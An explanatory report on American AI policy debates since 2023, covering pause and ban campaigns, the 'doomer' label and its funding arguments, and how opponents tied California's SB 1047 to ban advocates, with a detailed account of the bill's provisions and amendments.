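# How opponents of moderate AI regulation have used calls to ban or pause AI, and whether it worked

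## What do ban advocates and moderate regulators each want?

In American debates about artificial intelligence since 2023, ban advocates have publicly called on companies or governments to halt, pause or prohibit the development of advanced AI, either for a set time or until someone has shown that it is safe. Supporters of moderate regulation want development to continue under requirements such as safety plans, testing, incident reports, disclosure or liability. Many people in both camps fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some think it could cause human extinction. Investors, companies and officials who oppose the moderate laws have often described both camps as one movement of "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may cause human extinction.

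### The range of demands

The proposals run from promises that bind nobody to a worldwide prohibition:

- Voluntary commitments: In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their systems for dangers before release. Breaking the promise carried no penalty.
- Disclosure laws: Under California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, the largest developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis.
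- Liability and testing laws: California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of models costing more than $100 million test them for catastrophic risks and answer in court for some harms. Its campaigners argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that many leading developers already did similar testing.
- A temporary pause: In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.
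- A prohibition: In October 2025 the same institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

Several of these proposals depend on measuring the computation used in training, the process that turns data into a working model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. One Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centers, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one chip roughly three centuries, but developers use many thousands of chips at once.

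### The ban demands and their terms

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories wanted laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the same month as the letter. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and work on less powerful systems could continue.

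Much of the rest of the letter, which made the best-known demand for a pause, proposes moderate regulation. It lists new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, watermarks, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that these measures would take longer than six months and hoped the pause would build political will for them.

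Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little and did not sign it. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and did more than almost anyone to start the field of AI safety. In a Time article published on March 29, 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, other countries should be willing to destroy the cluster by air strike. He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that would reduce the risk of large training runs.

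The air-strike passage proposed that states enforce a treaty, not that individuals commit violence. In a reply that a commenter reproduced in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, Yudkowsky denied that he had meant a nuclear first strike on countries that refused to sign, or using nuclear weapons instead of conventional ones. The passage is still the harshest material any prominent ban advocate has given opponents, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was using it against the wider movement by June 2023.

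Street protests followed within weeks. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023 and took its name from the pause letter. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI*, by the Fortune reporter Goldman (2026), the group first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and later grew into local chapters around the world. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, leads a separate organization, PauseAI US.

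In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed halting the training of AI systems that surpass GPT-4 until developers knew how to make them safe and democratic institutions could control them. The proposal covered any system that had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or was expected by its developers to exceed GPT-4's abilities. A treaty and an international agency would enforce the halt. The group added that nobody may ever solve the problem of controlling such systems, in which case governments should never allow them. By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had changed its headline demand to a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems, without mentioning GPT-4.

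Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been involved in PauseAI, started Stop AI in 2024. They favored illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Both groups reject violence, but they faced hard questions after violent incidents in 2025 and 2026.

Stop AI's aims go much further than its parent's. It wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as smarter-than-human AI, destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, and disband the companies devoted to making them. It would also outlaw AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It would first limit training to 10²⁵ FLOP, then lower the limit for anything built on neural networks to 10¹² FLOP, which one H100 chip can perform in about a thousandth of a second. The group accepts that a phase-out might damage infrastructure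 but considers that better than extinction.

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. They want the computing power that could train such a system gathered at sites that several treaty powers can monitor. They suggest making it a crime to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international supervision. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips, according to Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*. Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, highlights another of their demands, that an international coalition destroy rogue data centers through "cyberattacks or sabotage".

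MIRI staff turned the idea into a draft agreement in November 2025, with the United States and China as the first parties. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the parties would forbid any training above 10²⁴ FLOP, although by 2025 developers had already trained about thirty models with more than ten times that amount. They would move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s (worth about $500,000) into monitored facilities and restrict research into more efficient training. They could use sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks against a state or group that tried to build superintelligence anyway. The draft restates Yudkowsky's enforcement passage in the language of arms control, with duties to limit collateral harm and a review of whether force was necessary and proportionate.

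The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls in one sentence for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably". Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), which covered the launch on October 22, named Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, among the signers. Hardin (2026), the institute's press officer, also listed the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

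The statement specifies no computing threshold or enforcement agency. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His reading of the word "prohibition" is generous but has some merit, because a ban that ends once developers can show safety follows the same logic as a very strict licensing rule.

Ban advocates also disagree about what to ban. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI want to prohibit superintelligence, but in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* they oppose halting data center construction in the United States, because developers could still create dangerous AI without new data centers.

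### Where the two camps overlap

Bengio was involved at every stage. He advised the institute's staff on the pause letter and signed it, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then listed him and Hinton first among the scientists he quoted on his California State Senate page about the bill. Both men signed the superintelligence statement a year later. Elon Musk also signed the pause letter, and the bill's supporters noted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* that he had praised SB 1047.

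The organizations also have close ties. Encode Justice, a youth group, co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and in October 2023 it published a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute in favor of licensing AI. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which "owes much of its specifics and support" to its three co-sponsors, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*. Leahy and Alfour open their case for prohibition with the same extinction statement, so it has served as a reason for both a testing law and a ban. The heads of the AI developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

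The main funding link between ban advocates and moderate regulators is the Future of Life Institute. It is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman, and in February 2026 it started a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules. Opponents who say the same people pay for bans and for moderate bills can accurately point to the institute.

Anthropic, which trains some of the most powerful models in the world, supported SB 53 and judged SB 1047 good on balance. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that it also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants binding rules for AI developers. MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, would end Anthropic's main business. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complained that some people in AI safety still see certain companies as "good guys", when all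 of them are in the same race.

### Where they part

Ban advocates and moderate regulators differ most plainly on whether a developer may train a larger model. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft would forbid training. A company above SB 53's threshold may proceed, but it has to write plans and file reports. SB 1047 would have required more, but a California State Assembly committee stressed in its analysis that the bill set up no licensing regime and banned no model for its size. The bill would have barred the use of a model only where the risk of mass casualties or huge economic damage was unreasonable.

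The camps also look to different lawmakers, though the divide is less clear. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the book campaign's page, states that no country can protect its people by legislating alone and asks for a treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's site, advises against smaller first steps that leave research running. A state disclosure law is close to irrelevant from that position. PauseAI also wants a global treaty, but it has urged the United States, "or California, specifically", to impose a pause at once, which puts its demand before the same legislature that dealt with SB 1047 and SB 53.

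Relations between the camps are often cool. AI safety organizations have mostly worked through jobs in laboratories, think tanks and government. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) attributes their caution about campaigning partly to a wish to be taken seriously. Anton Leicht, a researcher quoted in Transformer, warned that a popular movement exposes reasonable organizations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". MIRI has grown isolated, and Asterisk's reviewer sums up its stance as a belief that the rest of the field is delusional.

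Discrediting by association means attacking a proposal through the views, funders or conduct of people linked to it instead of through its text. The shared names and money make such an attack plausible here, and a legislator can reasonably listen to it, because a sponsor's wider aims can justify suspicion of a vague clause. PauseAI, for example, lists liability for AI developers among "other measures that effectively slow down" the technology, though it also argues that liability would make models safer. But a reporting duty requires the same things of a company whether the duty's supporters see it as sufficient or as a poor substitute for a ban, so an argument that a clause would stop development has to be based on what the clause requires.

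### How a state bill becomes law, and how Washington can override it

A legislator introduces a bill, often written with help from outside groups, which in California are called its sponsors. Committees hold hearings and amend the text. In nearly every state, two chambers must then pass the same version, and the governor signs or vetoes it. California's legislators can override a veto with two thirds of each chamber, but almost never do. Because bills can be amended along the way, opponents can win without killing one. Amendments to SB 53, for example, removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. Federal preemption bypasses this process. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws on the same matter where they conflict or where Congress has chosen to displace them. Congress can replace state laws with a national standard, or it can forbid states to act and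 set no standard of its own. Supporters of preemption usually argue that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies more than one national rule. According to Gage, the investors and technology executives behind Leading the Future, an election-spending network, want one federal law to preempt state laws.

### Four links from slogan to outcome

To show that ban advocacy weakened a moderate proposal, the evidence has to establish four links:

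1. Opponents associated the proposal with ban advocates.
2. Decision makers took up the association.
3. It changed a decision or the text of a bill.
4. This would not have happened without ban advocates.

The first of these links proves little on its own, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state senator proposes that AI companies report serious accidents within three days. A trade group calls the bill the "Shutdown Act" and runs advertisements that pair it with a quotation from a campaigner who wants every data center switched off. Newspapers repeat the name hundreds of times, so link one holds, and a committee chair uses it at a hearing, so link two holds. But months earlier, the chair and the rest of the majority had promised to vote no because of the cost of a new state office. The bill fails by exactly the margin the senator had counted before the advertisements ran. The slogan didn't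 change the result, so link three is missing.

Now suppose two undecided members vote no because of the advertisements, and the bill fails by one vote. Link three holds, but link four is still uncertain, because the trade group might have won over the same two members without the campaigner's quotation, by calling the bill a job killer.

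## Where did the "doomer" label come from, and what does it argue?

People on peak-oil forums in the 2000s used "doomer" for those who expected industrial society to collapse, and in 2018 it became the name of a 4chan cartoon of a despondent young man. By early 2023 it was a common online insult for people who thought AI might wipe out humanity. Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) made the insult part of an argument about law. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, published the essay on its website on June 6. The next day Fortune covered it under a headline about an attack on "doomers", in Gordon's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023). Ten days after the essay, the firm released a podcast, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which Andreessen explained why he thought the free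 market should decide AI's future.

### Baptists, Bootleggers and a cult

Andreessen considers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last, and thinks existing criminal law and AI-based defenses can handle it. He calls people who fear extinction the "original" doomers, but he also applies the word to people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and to those who expect mass unemployment. Many people in the latter two groups had no interest in a pause. The label therefore covered more than ban advocates from the start, and opponents could apply it to a bill about biased hiring software as easily as to one about catastrophes.

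Andreessen sorts the people who want regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle introduced this pairing in 1983 to explain why bans on Sunday liquor sales had support from both churchgoers, who disapproved of drinking, and illegal sellers, who gained customers when the legal shops closed. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His Bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government protected a few large AI companies from startups and from open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He thinks the Bootleggers usually win. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and writes that those banks are now much larger.

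Andreessen concedes that the Baptists may be right, but he expects the Bootleggers to benefit anyway. He then blurs the distinction between the two groups by treating people with jobs in AI safety, ethics or risk research as probable Bootleggers. "They are paid to be doomers," he writes. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some dangers. Jacobs also objected that Andreessen, who gets richer when AI companies succeed, never considers his own motives.

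Andreessen uses calls for air strikes to argue that AI risk has become a cult. He writes that some true believers want restrictions "ranging from a ban on AI development" to military strikes on data centers and nuclear war, and he links to Yudkowsky's Time article. He then attributes this position to the Baptists in general, and says he will question their motives, which he would not normally do, because the position is "already calling for physical violence". He likens AI risk to millenarianism, the belief that a great upheaval will transform society, by inserting "AI bans, airstrikes on datacenters, nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" into a Wikipedia definition as the upheaval. He writes that the cult's extreme beliefs "should not determine the future of laws and society".

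Andreessen's argument is weakest where it generalizes from one author, Yudkowsky, to everyone who wants regulation. Yudkowsky didn't sign even the pause letter because he thought it was too weak, and Jacobs calls him "scarcely a typical critic of AI". Andreessen never discusses audits or liability for harm, which the pause letter proposed alongside a pause, so his essay's only argument against them is the character of some people who might support them.

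His questions about evidence are harder to dismiss. He asks what hypothesis the believers are testing, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. These questions are a stronger objection to an open-ended ban than to testing rules and incident reports, which would produce some of the evidence he finds missing.

### The donors become the story

Andreessen mentioned in passing that the "cult" had wealthy donors, including, until recently, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Within months, critics were using the funding itself as an argument. Much of the money came from people connected with effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that began with causes such as global poverty. Some of its donors now fund work on catastrophic AI risk. The largest of these funders was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient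 Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

In October 2023, Fortune (2023) relayed Politico's report that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows' focus on long-term risks would distract Congress. Three days later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new policy groups with EA links and put Open Philanthropy's spending on preventing harm from future AI at more than $330 million. Some of the groups wanted limits on developing advanced models or tighter controls on chip exports to China. The groups did not all depend on the same donor. Eric Gastfriend, who co-founded an EA student group at Harvard, was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself,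 and the AI Policy Institute got its initial funding from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

AI companies were also helping to pay for congressional fellows. Five of them covered about 35 percent of the cost of a program run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. The association said the companies could not influence which fellows it hired or where it placed them.

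Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, did the most to combine such reports. In *2023*, a review of the year published in Techdirt, she estimated from EA funders' websites and public donation lists that EA organizations had put half a billion dollars into what she called the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014. She left out grants for work on more immediate problems such as fairness, privacy and jobs. She also mapped the ecosystem, which by her count had grown to hundreds of organizations, and argued that it was a top-down movement dependent on a few billionaires.

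David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, brought Weiss-Blatt's research to a much larger audience. In August 2025 he had sided with those who thought humans were still in control of AI, in a debate described in Lichtenberg's *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (2025). In November he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI, as Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). The $1 billion figure in Roytburg's account of the alleged plot comes from Weiss-Blatt, whose work Sacks cited. Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage them.

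As evidence that the "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticize technology policy, so the gap is weak evidence of American philanthropy's influence. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks himself said at Davos in January 2026 that optimism about AI was lower in Western countries generally, and he called the pessimism a "self-inflicted injury".

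Most Americans also had different worries from the donors. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Weiss-Blatt seems to agree, writing in an early 2026 issue of her newsletter, listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, that extinction warnings had "failed to resonate with the public". If she is right, the spending cannot explain much of the distrust that Sacks blamed on it. Extinction did become a mainstream worry in September 2026, but a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher triggered this, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

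### What the $1 billion counts

Weiss-Blatt's estimate grew as she added sources. Her first total of $500 million became $883 million in a later summary. Then, in an X post that survives as a bookmark in *Test Information Space*, she added $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, and rounded the result to "over $1 Billion". In Techdirt's *2024* she raised the total to $1.6 billion. She gives the two largest components, and the rest follows by subtraction:

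| Component | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy grants in three categories | about $780 million |
| Cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute | $665 million |
| Remainder, from other funders | about $155 million |

Only part of this money paid for advocacy. The three Open Philanthropy categories cover risks from advanced AI, global catastrophic risks, and building up the field that studies them. Weiss-Blatt regards all three as names for the same AI work, though "global catastrophic risks" normally includes pandemics and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy also funded technical research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Roytburg. Some grants reached a mass audience through the YouTube channels Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations, which received nearly $12 million between them by Weiss-Blatt's figures.

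The Future of Life Institute received the gift in Shiba Inu tokens, a cryptocurrency, and converted them into dollars. Adding the gift to the grants mixes money that one organization received with money that others had already paid out. Without it, the total falls to about $935 million over a decade. But the gift is the part of the total most clearly connected to ban advocacy, because the institute organized the pause letter and funds PauseAI.

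A newer figure has the opposite problem. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* put the 2025 spending of six EA-aligned grantmakers at $1.25 billion, but EA donors also support global health and animal welfare, so a total for all their giving would greatly overstate their spending on AI.

Neither Weiss-Blatt's annual reviews nor Roytburg's article includes a count of the mapped groups that want a pause or a ban. Roytburg describes them as promoting "strict regulation or even moratoriums", which combines two different demands, and notes that the map also includes university labs and blogs. The best available indication is the set of six policy proposals that Weiss-Blatt criticizes in her review of 2024:

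- *A Narrow Path* asked for a 20-year pause.
- The Center for AI Policy wanted strict licensing of developers, limits on open-source models, and civil and criminal liability.
- The Future of Life Institute wanted stringent regulation of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which it said would apply to fewer than ten existing systems.
- The International Center for Future Generations wanted to prohibit the open release of advanced models above the same threshold.
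- The Center for AI Safety wanted to prohibit open-source models above 10²³ FLOP.
- Gladstone AI, which wrote its plan under a $250,000 US government contract, suggested that releasing certain models could be grounds for jail.

One of the six proposals is a pause. Weiss-Blatt chose the six to show how "authoritarian" the groups had become, so ban advocates are probably no more common in the rest of the map, although the Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause the year before. The other proposals were not all mild, since a company whose whole business is open-source AI might find a ban on releasing models about as bad as a ban on training them.

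### Four arguments behind the label

Someone who calls a bill the work of doomers may be making any of four arguments:

- The bill is a first step toward a ban.
- The same donors pay for the bill's supporters and for ban advocates.
- The fear of AI serves somebody's business.
- Belief in extinction leads to extremism.

Andreessen made versions of all four arguments in one essay, and speakers often switch between them. But the arguments require different evidence, and some are much more relevant to the text of a bill than others.

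### A first step toward a ban

An opponent can accept that a bill bans nothing and still fear stricter rules later. Once a law creates an office, a definition of dangerous models and a computing threshold, later legislators can tighten them. A threshold fixed in FLOP also covers more developers over time without any amendment, because computing gets cheaper. One H100 chip would need about three years to reach the Center for AI Safety's figure of 10²³ FLOP, but a thousand could reach it in little more than a day. Weiss-Blatt points out that Llama 2, which Meta released for public download in 2023, had already passed it. Since the center's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, opponents had some reason to wonder what the bill's supporters would ask for later.

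Andreessen based his own version of the slippery slope argument on fights over social media. Once platforms had a framework for removing the worst content, he wrote, government agencies and activists demanded more and more removals. He called the slippery slope "not a fallacy" but "an inevitability".

Platforms, however, can change their rules overnight under private pressure. A legislature would have to pass another law to turn a reporting duty into a ban, and opponents would get another chance to defeat it. Ban advocates disagree about whether mild laws help them.

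This reply works only if the bill leaves the decision to the legislature. Some bills could let an agency lower a threshold, widen a definition or refuse permission for a training run without another vote. Legislators can therefore answer the argument by checking which powers the bill's text grants and to whom.

### The same donors

A state senator might hear from a think tank, a youth group, a polling organization and a fellow in a colleague's office, and conclude that four independent sources support a bill. If one donor funds all four, the senator has heard closer to one opinion than four. This version of the funding argument doesn't depend on a secret plot. The reporting from 2023 gives it some support. Matsakis judged that the new Washington groups shared a broad ideological tradition even where they disagreed on specifics.

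Conservative writers had extended the argument to state legislatures by 2026. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* alleges that the "EA network" has begun copying California's SB 53 in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. Pirate Wires (2026) predicted in August that stock sales by OpenAI and Anthropic would release well over $100 billion pledged to philanthropy.

The two organizations' donors overlap only partly. In her 2023 review, Weiss-Blatt wrote that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90 percent of the funds of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, while Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90 percent of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, a main backer of SB 1047. The cryptocurrency gift that she later described makes Musk's share much smaller, but it did not come from Open Philanthropy either. Matsakis noted that Open Philanthropy had also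 given the institute some of its funding.

Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the movement was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggested. He also said, correctly, that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it", but his reply does not address the problem of a senator counting one donor's opinion four times. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, blamed the money on both sides for polarizing the field, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

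Information about donors helps legislators decide how much weight to give each witness, but it does not change what the bill requires of companies.

### Somebody's business

The economic argument starts from compliance costs. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million would spend 20 percent. The large company might welcome the law because it hurts smaller rivals much more. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where a company or industry shapes the rules to its own advantage.

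Andreessen could point to the AI executives who had signed the extinction statement a week before his essay appeared. By 2026 the charge had narrowed to Anthropic. Super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump accused "doomers" of promoting rules that would favor the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

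Some critics of the industry believe the fear helps large companies avoid laws, whereas Andreessen thinks it produces laws those companies want. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered unfavorable science by asking for more research. In this account, AI companies dwell on possible future risks to protect themselves from evidence and regulation today. Each view could be right about particular companies, but the two effects can't both be dominant.

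The companies' behavior fits neither account neatly. Meta and OpenAI are among the largest developers, and both have backed political groups that want fewer restrictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized its safety practices, told the Inquirer that safety advocates were not raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw a real risk that many advocates were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

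A legislator can test the cost argument without knowing anyone's motives. In the invented example, an exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue would remove the startup's burden. SB 1047 and SB 53 both had thresholds that left out most startups. Such exemptions address most of the complaint about small companies. They do less for a startup that builds on a large company's open-source model, because a rule that discouraged the large company from releasing the model would harm the startup too. How well Andreessen's economic argument applies to a moderate bill therefore depends heavily on the bill's thresholds, exemptions and liability clauses.

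### Beliefs and extremism

Someone who believes that an AI lab is about to kill everyone may conclude that violence against it is justified. In 2023 Andreessen cited Yudkowsky's article and California's history of violent cults as evidence of this danger. At the end of 2024, after UnitedHealthcare's chief executive was killed, Weiss-Blatt warned in Techdirt that some believers were "playing with the idea of killing AI developers" and that one person would be enough to carry it out.

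The argument gained force in April 2026, when an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that industry insiders, including OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence, as Weiss-Blatt acknowledges, though she wanted them to condemn it more strongly. Belief in a serious risk of catastrophe is far more common than violence. Axios reports that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher, and many people who hold such views work at the companies building AI. Violence by believers is also poor evidence about whether a belief is true, since people have committed violence for both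 true and false beliefs.

The danger is a good reason for campaigners to choose their words carefully and for the police to investigate threats. But the argument about extremism doesn't help a legislator decide whether an AI company should publish its safety plan or report an accident.

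## How did opponents tie SB 1047 to people who want AI stopped?

Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023, three months after Andreessen's essay, and introduced the bill the following February. The California Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024. By July the argument over it was so bitter that Wiener compared it to the feud between the Jets and the Sharks in *West Side Story*, as Goldman reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024). Many of the investors, AI researchers and political writers who opposed the bill objected to its wording, and several also objected to the beliefs, donors or plans of its supporters.

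### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) became responsible for the new version if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

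The rules concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included crimes on that scale that a model committed with little human supervision. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

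A developer would have had to do the following:

1. Before training, protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact trade secrets and similar material.
2. Before release, test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. A developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
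3. Throughout, report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. After release, a senior executive also had to sign an annual statement of compliance.

SB 1047 would have barred developers from silencing or punishing employees, contractors or unpaid advisers who told the state about violations or dangerous models. It would also have required companies that rented out very large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

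Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum fines would be $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also ask for damages and court orders.

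Opponents called the shutdown rule a "kill switch". The bill required a developer to be able to stop a training run and turn off every copy of the model under its control. The developer had to describe in its safety protocol when it would do so, but could choose those conditions itself.

### What the August amendments removed

Wiener made his largest concessions on August 15, 2024. The table is based on Nathan Calvin's summary in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety's political arm, which co-sponsored the bill.

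| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", the usual test in negligence law |
| Fines for unsafe practices | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Lying in a compliance document | Perjury, a crime | Existing civil rules on false documents |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
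| Court orders | Text named shutdown and deletion of a model | Text named neither |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent cost threshold | No duties below $10 million |

The amendments also let developers choose their specific tests before release rather than before training, as the earlier text had required. Anthropic had asked for the limit on fines. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), this limit significantly weakened the bill's protection, because the state could not fine developers until a catastrophe had happened or was close.

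### How far this was from a pause

SB 1047 let companies keep training more powerful models. Even the clause against models with an unreasonable risk exempted training and evaluation, so a company that found its model could help design a pathogen could keep it in the laboratory while working on safeguards. PauseAI's proposal that autumn would have halted training above 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 1047's duties began at ten times that amount, and Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had reached that threshold.

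In May, Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, listed stricter ideas that he had rejected, including a state license for releasing a frontier model, automatic liability for any damage, and a right for the public to sue developers. He also acknowledged the only provision that could have stopped a project. The attorney general could block a company from developing or releasing a model, but only after proving in court that the company's behavior posed an imminent threat to public safety. The pause letter, by contrast, asked every laboratory to stop, whatever its safety record.

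### Attacks on what supporters believed

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that regulation of AI research depended on an "illusion of 'existential risks'" promoted by "a handful of delusional think tanks". The Stack used these words in the subheading of *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech*. According to VentureBeat, he was still arguing in September 2024 that such fears were premature and might harm open research, while his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton urged Governor Newsom to sign the bill.

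In a summer 2024 post in his newsletter From the New World, Brian Chau called the Center for AI Safety "an extremist organization" that thought AI research was likely to cause human extinction. From this he concluded that "the bill is designed to harm AI research itself". He also warned that "unelected decels" (people who want to slow technology down) would run the new regulator.

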